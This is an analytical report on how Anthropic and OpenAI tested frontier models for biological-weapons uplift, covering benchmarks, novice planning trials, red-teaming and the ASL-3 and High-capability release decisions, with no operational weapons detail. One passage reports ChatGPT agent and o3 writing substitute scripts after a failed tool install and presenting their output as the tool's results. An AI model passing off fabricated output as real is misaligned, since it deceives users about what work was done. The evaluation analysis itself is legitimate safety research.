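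An attacker can browse the web, so a developer wants to count what a model gains from reading papers and exclude only what it gains from finding the test's answers. The cleanest way to do this is to use unpublished questions. OpenAI's 350 virology questions were unpublished, so OpenAI could attribute the gain from browsing on them to useful research.

OpenAI compared deep research's scores with and without web access on biology tests that were already public. Browsing added one percentage point on open-ended ProtocolQA, two on BioLP-bench, and three on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. These small gains suggest that the model was not looking up the answers, but they can't show whether it had learned some of them in training, because that would raise both scores.

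### Tacit knowledge and knowledge of weapons

OpenAI also wrote an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy behind the tasks in its 2024 trial. The questions cover the same five stages as that trial and focus on points where someone without tacit knowledge would get stuck. OpenAI intended some to be answerable only by people who knew the relevant papers' authors or others in the field, and the rest only by people who had tried the procedure themselves.

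Deep research scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it. For human experts with doctorates, OpenAI put the 80th percentile at 63% and the consensus at 80%. By July, all the models it tested scored above the 80th-percentile expert, but none scored above the consensus.

Both "better than most experts" and "worse than experts" therefore describe this result accurately. The first seems more relevant to one person working alone, who would want an adviser better than four in five specialists. A developer that became concerned only when a model matched the consensus would be using a standard that most of the individual experts had failed to meet. AI Frontiers makes a similar complaint about company thresholds, under which it argues real virologists would count as "not concerning enough". However, a virologist is dangerous partly because of skills that no written test measures, so a model might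 need a higher score than the virologist to pose the same risk.

The score without browsing also bears on the older dispute about whether models could provide anything that a search engine could not find. OpenAI had designed these questions to be obscure to outsiders, and the model answered two-thirds of them without looking anything up. The score alone doesn't show why, but the training data may have contained more practical know-how than the question writers expected. Or broad knowledge of biology may often be enough to eliminate the wrong options, in which case the questions tested less tacit knowledge than intended.

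Anthropic's most direct test of weapons knowledge gave the least alarming result. Staff with biosecurity experience at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote 33 questions about specific steps in making a biological weapon. In the summer of 2024, three groups answered them: novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with doctorates in that field. External specialists marked the answers by hand. A model would reach Anthropic's threshold if it matched or beat the experts on at least 27 questions.

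Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each beaten them on 18. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards than the others, even though it scored no higher on this test. But a difference of one question means very little. If a model had an even chance of beating the experts on each question, luck alone would typically move its score by about three. Anthropic also considered the marking unreliable. The result is some evidence that these models lacked important weapons knowledge, but it can't show whether Opus 4 knew more than its predecessors.

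### A mixed pattern

| Test | Human comparison | Models by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 60% | Deep research: 90% |
| VCT, multiple select | 22.1% average | o3: 43.8% |
| 350 virology questions, single answer | 40% average | Deep research: 62% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% consensus | Deep research: 72% |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human baseline on each | Opus 4: level or ahead on three |
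| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% average | o3: 78% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42% median; 54% consensus | All below 42% |
| Deloitte's 33 questions | Experts' answers | Opus 4: ahead on 17 |

The models were furthest ahead on closed questions, which included the right answer among the options. They did worse on questions that required a written answer, and Opus 4 did worst on interpreting figures. But the models clearly beat the experts on the VCT, which is about practical problems, and this suggests they had more than book knowledge. The VCT also includes images, which didn't prevent Claude from passing the experts.

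Outside research found similarly uneven results. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes an evaluation of 27 leading models on eight biology benchmarks. Several models matched or beat experts on the biology questions in WMDP and in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that when researchers rebuilt LAB-Bench with open answers and more realistic materials, accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model.

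OpenAI had already drawn a conclusion from its own mixed results in February 2025, when it wrote in the deep research card that several of its biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Outside experts who had seen the results and briefly tried the model thought it would not fully enable the average novice. The two judgments are compatible, since a model can meaningfully help novices without fully enabling them.

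### When a test stops helping

In May 2025, Anthropic called the VCT saturated, meaning that the test was no longer useful for a particular decision. The word usually means that models answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them, but even o3 was still missing more than half the questions at the time.

Anthropic used the VCT as a rule-out evaluation and set the threshold at the experts' average of 22.1%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded that threshold, and Anthropic had released the model under ASL-2. Opus 4 then scored slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4 scored lower, though still above the experts. Since the test could not rule out any of the three models, Anthropic had to base its case for treating Opus 4 differently on other evidence, mainly an uplift trial and long virology tasks.

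Anthropic could have set a second threshold at, say, 40%, but nobody knew what that score would imply about danger, whereas the experts' average at least had an obvious meaning. In general, a threshold based on human performance works only until models pass it. After that, a higher score shows that a model has improved, but not whether the improvement matters.

One response is to keep only the questions that models still fail. When SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI in July 2025, it picked 15 VCT questions that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and 10 easier ones as a control. Much like o3, the agent got the easier questions right and the hard ones wrong. Another response is to make the format harder. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lists a multiple-select virology test and TroubleshootingBench, in which the model must find and fix real errors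 in protocols written by experts.

New tests may only postpone the difficulty of ruling out a threshold. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the next threshold up, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. But the company found that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was approaching or surpassing high levels on the rule-out tests.

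### VCT scores in 2026

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full VCT. That was the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and it exceeded the score of every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored all the experts. The best score had risen by about eight points in the year since o3, so the VCT can still rank models even though the experts' average no longer separates them.

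Safeguards have made some of these tests harder to run. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's companion test, which covers high-risk human pathogens. SecureBio can score such a model on the questions it answers, but those may not be typical of the rest. GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the questions on the same test and scored 64.7%, but SecureBio tested a version with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off.

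## Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but applied the ASL-3 safeguards only to Opus 4. Its tests of biological knowledge gave little reason to treat the two models differently. Anthropic relied instead on a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, three days of probing by specialists, and long virology tasks that the models worked through alone.

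### A commitment made before the results

Anthropic had partly made the decision before it finished testing Opus 4. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it judged that ASL-2 was enough because the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold, but it saw a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3. Normally the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, writes a report and a second team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first results were hard to interpret, and the two teams went through several rounds of argument before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

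After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that it needed them. It wanted the protections working before its policy required them, and it expected the first version to need a lot of correction. Anthropic would therefore probably have applied the ASL-3 label to Opus 4 even after somewhat milder test results, so the label by itself is weak evidence of danger, and the test results are better evidence.

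### The trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic ran two planning trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with its own employees and one with outside participants recruited through a contractor, Sepal. Each person had 12 hours, spread over two days, to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control groups had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

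The outside participants averaged 24% with the internet alone and 50% with Claude. Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both trials, the group with Claude scored about 2.1 times as high as the group without it.

Anthropic had registered in advance that an average of 80% in the group with Claude would indicate ASL-3 capability, and that an average below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. Both averages fell between these thresholds. One employee with Claude scored 91%, but no participant in either trial produced a convincing plan without a critical failure. The rubric gives credit for each correct part, so a plan can score highly and still not work.

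The scores also varied much more among participants with Claude (±20 or 21 points) than among those without it (±9). If these figures are standard deviations, Claude helped some participants far more than others. The most successful users may be more relevant than the average user to a threshold about rare attackers.

### The trial with Claude Opus 4

For the May trial, Anthropic recruited outside participants through Sepal and a second contractor, Mercor, in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days, and Deloitte again graded the plans. Participants with a model could also use Claude's Research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The table compares the results with those from February. The last column shows 2.8 times each control group's score, the limit of what Anthropic considered acceptable.

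| Model and participants | Internet only | With the model | Ratio | Score needed for 2.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1× | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1× | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, updated rubric | not published | not published | 1.53× | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× | 70% |
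| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× | 70% |

The 38-point gap between the Opus 4 group and its control group is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few participants. But every participant, with or without a model, still made at least one critical failure. Anthropic later reported that plans written with Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, contained substantially fewer critical failures.

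Deloitte had changed its rubric between the two rounds, and under the new one the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. Comparing the two system cards directly therefore shows a modest rise, from about 2.1 to 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, but on the new rubric the ratio rose from 1.53 to 2.53.

The larger rise is the fairer measure, although some of it may come from the Research tools or from different participants. The comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoids most of these problems, because both groups worked under the same conditions and Anthropic compared both with the same control score. Opus 4 users scored 21 points higher than Sonnet 4 users. But Anthropic had tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model, so the gap between the released models may be smaller.

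The change of rubric also raises a doubt about the thresholds, because a fixed limit on a ratio means little if a new rubric can change the ratio substantially. Anthropic kept the same limits of 2.8× and 5× in both rounds, although the new rubric had lowered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by more than a quarter. If it lowered the ratio for Opus 4 in the same proportion, the old rubric would have given about 3.5×, well over the lower limit. Anthropic published no such figure, and the effect may have been different for better plans.

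### What 2.8× and 5× meant

Anthropic had concluded from its analysis of possible attacks that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk at an acceptable level, and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Applied to a control score of 25%, these limits become

2.8 × 25% = 70%

5 × 25% = 125%.

The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, their score would have been only 4× as high. A ratio of 5× was possible only if the control group scored 20% or less. The trial could therefore help show that the model was below the threshold, but with this control score, no result could have reached the upper limit of 5×.

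Anthropic gave another upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it is impossible too, since it would require a score of 105%. It more likely means an average score of 80%, the threshold Anthropic had set for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score of 80% would be 3.2 times the control score, and Opus 4 fell 17 percentage points short of it.

The impossible figure probably arose because the limits came from a trial measured on a different scale. In February, Anthropic had described 5× as the danger point for a "real-world" trial, in which participants would either succeed or fail. A fivefold rise is quite possible there, because very few novices would succeed without a model. Anthropic then used similar limits for its written trial. It considered this conservative, because a written plan leaves out practical obstacles that would presumably reduce a model's benefit.

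A ratio of scores can also understate the change in a person's chances of carrying out an attack. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which must go right, and a person's score is their chance of getting each step right. A score of 25% would then give about one chance in a million of success, and a score of 63% about one in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase. But if everyone fails at the same difficult step, a better score on the other nine makes no difference. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, which it did not publish.

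### How close Opus 4 came

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53× was below the acceptable limit of 2.8×, but Anthropic decided that the result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

The uncertainty in the scores supports this. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, so the top of its range was 76%, above the 70% that corresponds to 2.8×. The control score was also uncertain, and a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9×.

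Anthropic didn't specify what "±13%" means. If it is the standard deviation among participants, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.7× to 3.6×. If it is a 95% interval for the average score, the interval for the ratio is 1.4× to 4.4×. Either way, the true ratio could be above the 2.8× limit. A trial several times as large might have settled whether Opus 4 was under the limit, but it would not have resolved the doubts about the limit itself.

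The same reasoning would have cast doubt on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its upper figures in February were 71% for outside participants and 77% for employees, both slightly above the scores needed for 2.8×. Anthropic had still judged that model sufficiently far from the threshold, so uncertainty in the trial can't be the whole reason for treating Opus 4 differently. Opus 4's average was closer to the threshold, and the other evidence of risk was stronger.

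### Deloitte's red-teaming

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning each model about the difficult parts of weapons development, using both the ordinary version and a helpful-only one. Anthropic asked them to report whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, but did not set a pass mark.

In February, the specialists found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still made errors that would have prevented success. In May, they reported that Opus 4 posed "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process, though Anthropic noted that the model still performed poorly in other key parts. Some outside testers also told the company that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried before.

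Experts can notice things that a rubric misses, such as whether a model recovers from a misunderstanding or keeps a long piece of work consistent. But outsiders can't check the experts' judgment, because Anthropic published only a few sentences of it. The judgment also wasn't fully independent of the other results. Deloitte graded the planning trial, wrote the weapons knowledge questions and helped develop the long virology tasks, so a mistaken view at Deloitte about which steps are hardest could have affected those three results as well as the experts' judgment.

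### The long virology tasks

The other main evidence came from tests without human participants. Anthropic developed two long tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific contractor. Each task covers obtaining a particular pathogen. The model has to design the workflow and the laboratory protocols, and it has access to specialised software. The rule-out and rule-in thresholds were again 0.50 and 0.80.

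| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.83 | 0.720 |

Opus 4 passed the upper line on the first task and fell between the two lines on the second. This was the only published test in which Opus 4 crossed a line Anthropic had set for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its concern. It explained more fully in November, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, that passing a rule-in evaluation does not automatically mean a model has reached the threshold, because the two decision-makers have to weigh all the evidence.

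There were good reasons not to treat the 0.83 score as decisive. It was reported as "max of 5", which presumably means the best of five attempts. If a model's attempts averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of five would typically score about 0.82. The second task used "pass@5", which normally counts a success if any of five attempts is correct. If every part of that task were equally hard, a model that got each part right in 22% of attempts would score about 0.72. An attacker can also try five times, but a novice may not be able to tell which answer is right.

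Opus 4 had also improved mainly on the design of molecular sequences, and much less on the laboratory protocols. This fits the red-teamers' impression that the model was much better at some parts of the process and still weak at others.

The February score of 69.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't belong in the table. Anthropic reported in May that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these tasks, yet Sonnet 4 scored only 0.55 and 0.635, so the tasks or the scoring must have changed.

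### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Several tests did not rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 either. It scored above the rule-out line on both long virology tasks and above the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4 was below the *rule-in* line on the long tasks, but staying below that line is a much easier standard for a model to meet than the one Anthropic's policy generally applies.

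The case for ASL-2 for Sonnet 4 therefore depended on the planning trial and the red-teaming. In the trial, Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70× was close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53×, and its upper score of 53% was well below 70%. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. If ASL-2 had been right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was probably right for Sonnet 4, which was only slightly better.

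Anthropic went further in its report on the new safeguards and wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". That seems too strong. If "±" marks a 95% interval, the range for Sonnet 4's true ratio extends to about 3.0×, just over the limit. The group had also used a weaker snapshot than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

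### Kaplan's account

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME when the company released Opus 4. He said the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He added that, according to Anthropic's modelling, it might be possible for someone to try to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

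This sounds more alarming than the system card, which emphasised that every plan contained a critical failure. But Kaplan also distinguished between a risk that had been proven and one that could not be ruled out. He said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but that the company was not claiming to know "for sure this model is risky". Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it did not need the stricter standard.

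Kaplan justified the caution by pointing to the scale of the possible harm. Most attacks a terrorist could carry out might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. By this reasoning, even a small probability that Opus 4 could enable a novice to cause harm on that scale justified considerable inconvenience to ordinary users. The argument depends on the safeguards imposing a fairly small burden, and Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was aiming them narrowly at the most dangerous misuse to avoid affecting customers.

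Kaplan also described Opus 4's performance in the trials as "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models. The published figures clearly support the comparison with Google search. They are less conclusive about the earlier model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic did not publish its scores under the new rubric or the uncertainty in those scores.

### A provisional decision that lasted

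In May 2025, Anthropic was still evaluating whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. In August, it released Claude Opus 4.1 under the same precautionary safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the update was too small to require a new assessment under the company's policy.

In September, Anthropic described ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "precautionary, provisional" and wrote that it had still not determined whether Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 had passed the threshold. Anthropic had run only automated tests on Sonnet 4.5, with no new trial of human planners, and chose ASL-3 because the model outperformed Opus 4.1 on many of those tests. Sonnet 4.5 is a mid-sized model, and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had been released without ASL-3 protections four months earlier.

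By November the results of the automated tests were clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both passed the rule-in line on the two long virology tasks, with Sonnet 4.5 scoring 0.89 and 0.88 and Opus 4.5 scoring 0.845 and 0.912. Anthropic called ASL-3 "appropriate" for Opus 4.5 and then focused on whether the model had reached the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

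| Release | Model | Anthropic's decision on help to novices |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3, carried over from Opus 4 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3, provisional |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2; need for ASL-3 ruled out |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners | "Hard to be confident"; safeguards at least equal to ASL-3 |
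| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Treated as able to help significantly |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as able to help significantly |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as able to help significantly |

Anthropic never published a firm answer on whether Opus 4 passed the threshold for significant help with known weapons, and has since retired the model. In its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) still found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" this threshold. It treats its models as having passed, and calls this approach conservative.

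The company's wording has been somewhat inconsistent. In its summary of Sonnet 5, Anthropic came close to an affirmative finding when it wrote, "We think it is capable of significantly helping" people with basic technical backgrounds to produce known weapons. A month later, for the stronger Opus 5, Anthropic went back to saying that no model's status was certain. This suggests that the company now thinks its models can probably give this kind of help but has no test that would establish it.

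### Virology trials of later models

Anthropic's later trials with people mostly concerned the higher threshold, so they used harder tasks and participants with more expertise. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked experts to write a complete plan for making a virus that is difficult to produce. Anthropic reported that the model was "meaningfully more helpful" than its predecessors, and that participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors. But the remaining errors would still have caused the protocols to fail. In a virology trial of Opus 4.6, people with the model also made fewer critical mistakes than people working alone, but did not fully succeed.

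An online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 2*, reports that participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. No one produced a complete protocol. An anonymous wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives an average of 11.6 for a group with only the internet, and 6.5 rather than 6.6 for Opus 4.6.

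If these figures are right, using a model eliminated more than half of the serious mistakes, which is a clear benefit even for trained biologists. The trend across models is less consistent, since Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5. That may be chance, so a difference of one failure between two models may not mean much. The most important outcome is a plan with no critical failure, and as in the 2025 trials, no one produced one.

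Anthropic ran a second trial of Mythos Preview in which biology PhD graduates wrote scenarios for a catastrophic attack. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, as did those the model produced by itself. Experts, however, could consistently write largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplied the abilities people already had. If so, it would help specialists more than novices, although the company's lower threshold concerns novices.

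### The policy in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it made a small update in April. The policy still uses "ASL-3" to name a set of safeguards but no longer uses AI Safety Levels for the thresholds. The lower biological threshold became CB-1, which covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers models that can significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic still measures uplift against the tools of 2023.

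Under its new policy, Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but the answer has less effect on what the company does. Anthropic now gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk, and it may spend less effort on the threshold question if adequate safeguards are already in place. This is sensible for deciding how to protect a model, but it also gives the company less reason to find out whether Opus 4 or any of its successors could really have enabled a novice, which outsiders would need to know to judge the decision of May 2025.

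The definition of CB-2 is also a problem. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" to the relevant groups by making them more productive. It meant a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and expected to revise the wording. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It believed that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

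Outside reviewers have asked for stronger evidence on this threshold. After the release of Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and carry out independent risk assessments. The reviewers knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May.

For the lower threshold, Anthropic now applies the heightened safeguards even to small models. In October 2025 it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and ruled out the need for ASL-3. A year later it treated the model's successor, Haiku 5.5, as meeting CB-1 based on automated tests alone, and gave it the same biological filters as the much larger Opus 5.

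## OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability when it released the product on 17 July 2025. It argued that its models had been close to the High threshold for months, and that enough small improvements would eventually cause one of them to cross it. OpenAI had no result comparable to the one Anthropic had when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, which came from a trial where people using the model scored close to a limit Anthropic had set.

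### From Low to "on the cusp"

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In August 2024, seven months after publishing its trial with GPT-4, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats. The model's overall rating was Medium, but only because of its ability to persuade people.

Later that year OpenAI rated o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, Medium in biology because it had found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It did not think o1 would enable non-experts to reproduce one, since they would still lack the laboratory skills. The first rise in OpenAI's biological rating was therefore based on help to experts, although the High threshold concerns help to novices.

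In February 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In April it released o3, which it placed below High. By then it had dropped the two levels below High from its framework, so a model just under the threshold had the same official status as one far below it.

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that o3 and other current models "remain below the High capability threshold" but that it expected upcoming models to reach it. It admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. It was investing in laboratory studies of how well novices perform harmless tasks with a model's help, but was putting safeguards in place without waiting for the results. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had largely prepared its decision before it published any test results for the model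 concerned.

### An argument from small steps

The ChatGPT agent card describes OpenAI's previous models as "already on the cusp of High capability classification". ChatGPT agent was only an incremental improvement on them, but OpenAI believed that such improvements together "can move the model across the High capability threshold". It chose to apply the safeguards as though this had happened.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability without measuring whether it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had evidence that its models were improving and that the threshold was probably near, but it did not know exactly where the threshold was. To measure a crossing, it would have needed a test with a score that corresponded to the threshold, such as a trial showing that novices could do something dangerous with the model that they could not do without it.

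Suppose that biological ability could be scored on a single scale, and that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110. A model that scored 94 would have a 20% chance of being over the threshold. Successors that scored 97 and 100 would have chances of 35% and 50%. No single step would show that a model had crossed the threshold, but at some point the developer could no longer reasonably assume that its model was below it. How soon the developer should act depends on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the safeguards are.

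The argument's weakness is that it isn't specific to any one model. OpenAI could have used it for o3 in April, or waited and used it for the model after ChatGPT agent. The case for acting in July therefore depends on what testers found when they used ChatGPT agent.

### What the testers found

OpenAI's own tests did not show a clear jump, with mixed scores on the virology, protocol and tacit-knowledge tests. OpenAI also used long-answer questions, written with Gryphon Scientific, that covered the same five stages as its 2024 trial. ChatGPT agent and o3, both with web browsing, scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI concluded that models with browsing seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five. But it gave no human score for comparison, and since both models passed 20%, this result can't explain why they received different labels.

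SecureBio had eight people test a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They found it about as capable as o3, but better on tasks that benefited from finding and analysing many sources. The clearest example came from World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of expertise that few scientists have. SecureBio chose ten questions that required an extensive literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

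This is some evidence of improvement, but ten questions is a very small sample. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would still have answered at least four correctly about one time in 20. The choice of questions may also have favored the agent. If o3 had failed some of them through bad luck, almost any other model would look better on the same set.

SecureBio's other results were mixed. On two other tests the agent scored below o3, but its behaviour had apparently changed during testing, and it was answering after about 15 seconds instead of searching at length. It partly completed a simulated task about acquiring a pathogen, avoiding an error that had tended to stop earlier models. When it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results, which a novice would probably not notice.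 o3 had done the same after similar failures.

Two SecureBio virologists, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, also questioned the model for about ten hours. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models had, which made obscure publications easier to find. The model could also combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in response to a single request.

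*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a post by Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, about the argument that models only repeat what is on the internet. Barak wrote that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". He added that biological security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill than nuclear security does, because biological materials are easier to get.

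SecureBio's results support a narrower claim than Barak's. The agent's main advantage over o3 was better searching, and much of what it found was already published. Better searching can still provide uplift, but how much depends on how far a novice would get with a search engine alone. SecureBio compared the agent with other models and experts, not with novices.

OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed about as well as a subject-matter expert on questions and troubleshooting, but worse when it had to carry out tasks itself, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. The experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but it still gave wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced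 person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

The rating of 7.7 is the average impression of seven people, with no comparison group, and should not be read as a 77% chance of success. The estimate of how much delay errors would cause is more informative, but its importance depends on the definition used. A delay of several months would use up much of the year that Anthropic allows its hypothetical novice, whereas OpenAI's definition has no time limit. The experts thought the real threat would come from "a resourceful novice" who was willing to persist.

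The experts expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most, and thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. The evidence of uplift was therefore strongest for users more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's threshold. However, OpenAI's analysis of possible attacks included direct help to experts as a second route to harm, and OpenAI guarded against that too.

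Signature Science, a contractor that had also worked on Anthropic's long virology tasks, tested whether the model could help create new biological threats. Its experts found that the model could summarise published work on the subject effectively but gave no significant uplift in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of its conversations as Critical. The High designation is about known threats, so these findings are consistent with it.

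### The trial with novices

OpenAI ran a controlled trial with novices but reported it among the tests of its safeguards, where it is easy to miss. It first tried the method on experienced red-teamers with no background in biosafety, then recruited contractors with backgrounds in science and technical fields other than biology. After at least a day of getting used to ChatGPT agent, each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a different biological agent. Participants could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and could also use ChatGPT agent for the other.

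| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| B | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The group sizes suggest that those who took quiz A without the agent took quiz B with it, and vice versa. If so, averaging the two differences removes most of the effect of one group being more able than the other. The average gain is about 2.5 points.

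OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the agent's effect was greater than that. It reported p-values of 0.95 for quiz A and 0.99 for quiz B. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6 standard deviations, a result as low as the one on quiz A would have occurred about 5% of the time, and one as low as that on quiz B about 1% of the time. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect, but these p-values do not show that the agent made no difference.

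The results are much weaker evidence against a moderate effect than against a large one. The published intervals imply that the agent's effect on quiz A could have been anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, a third of the control group's score. OpenAI also chose to test whether the effect was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, which was very unlikely to produce a significant result. With groups of this size, the true effect would have had to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

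The participants also used a version of the product with safeguards. If the agent did not help them much, the cause may be its limited ability or the safeguards. The High threshold concerns the model's underlying ability, which this trial did not measure. An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months of persistent use that OpenAI thought an attacker would need. OpenAI later cited the trial as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". That is fair only if "significant" means large, and only for the product with safeguards on a short written test.

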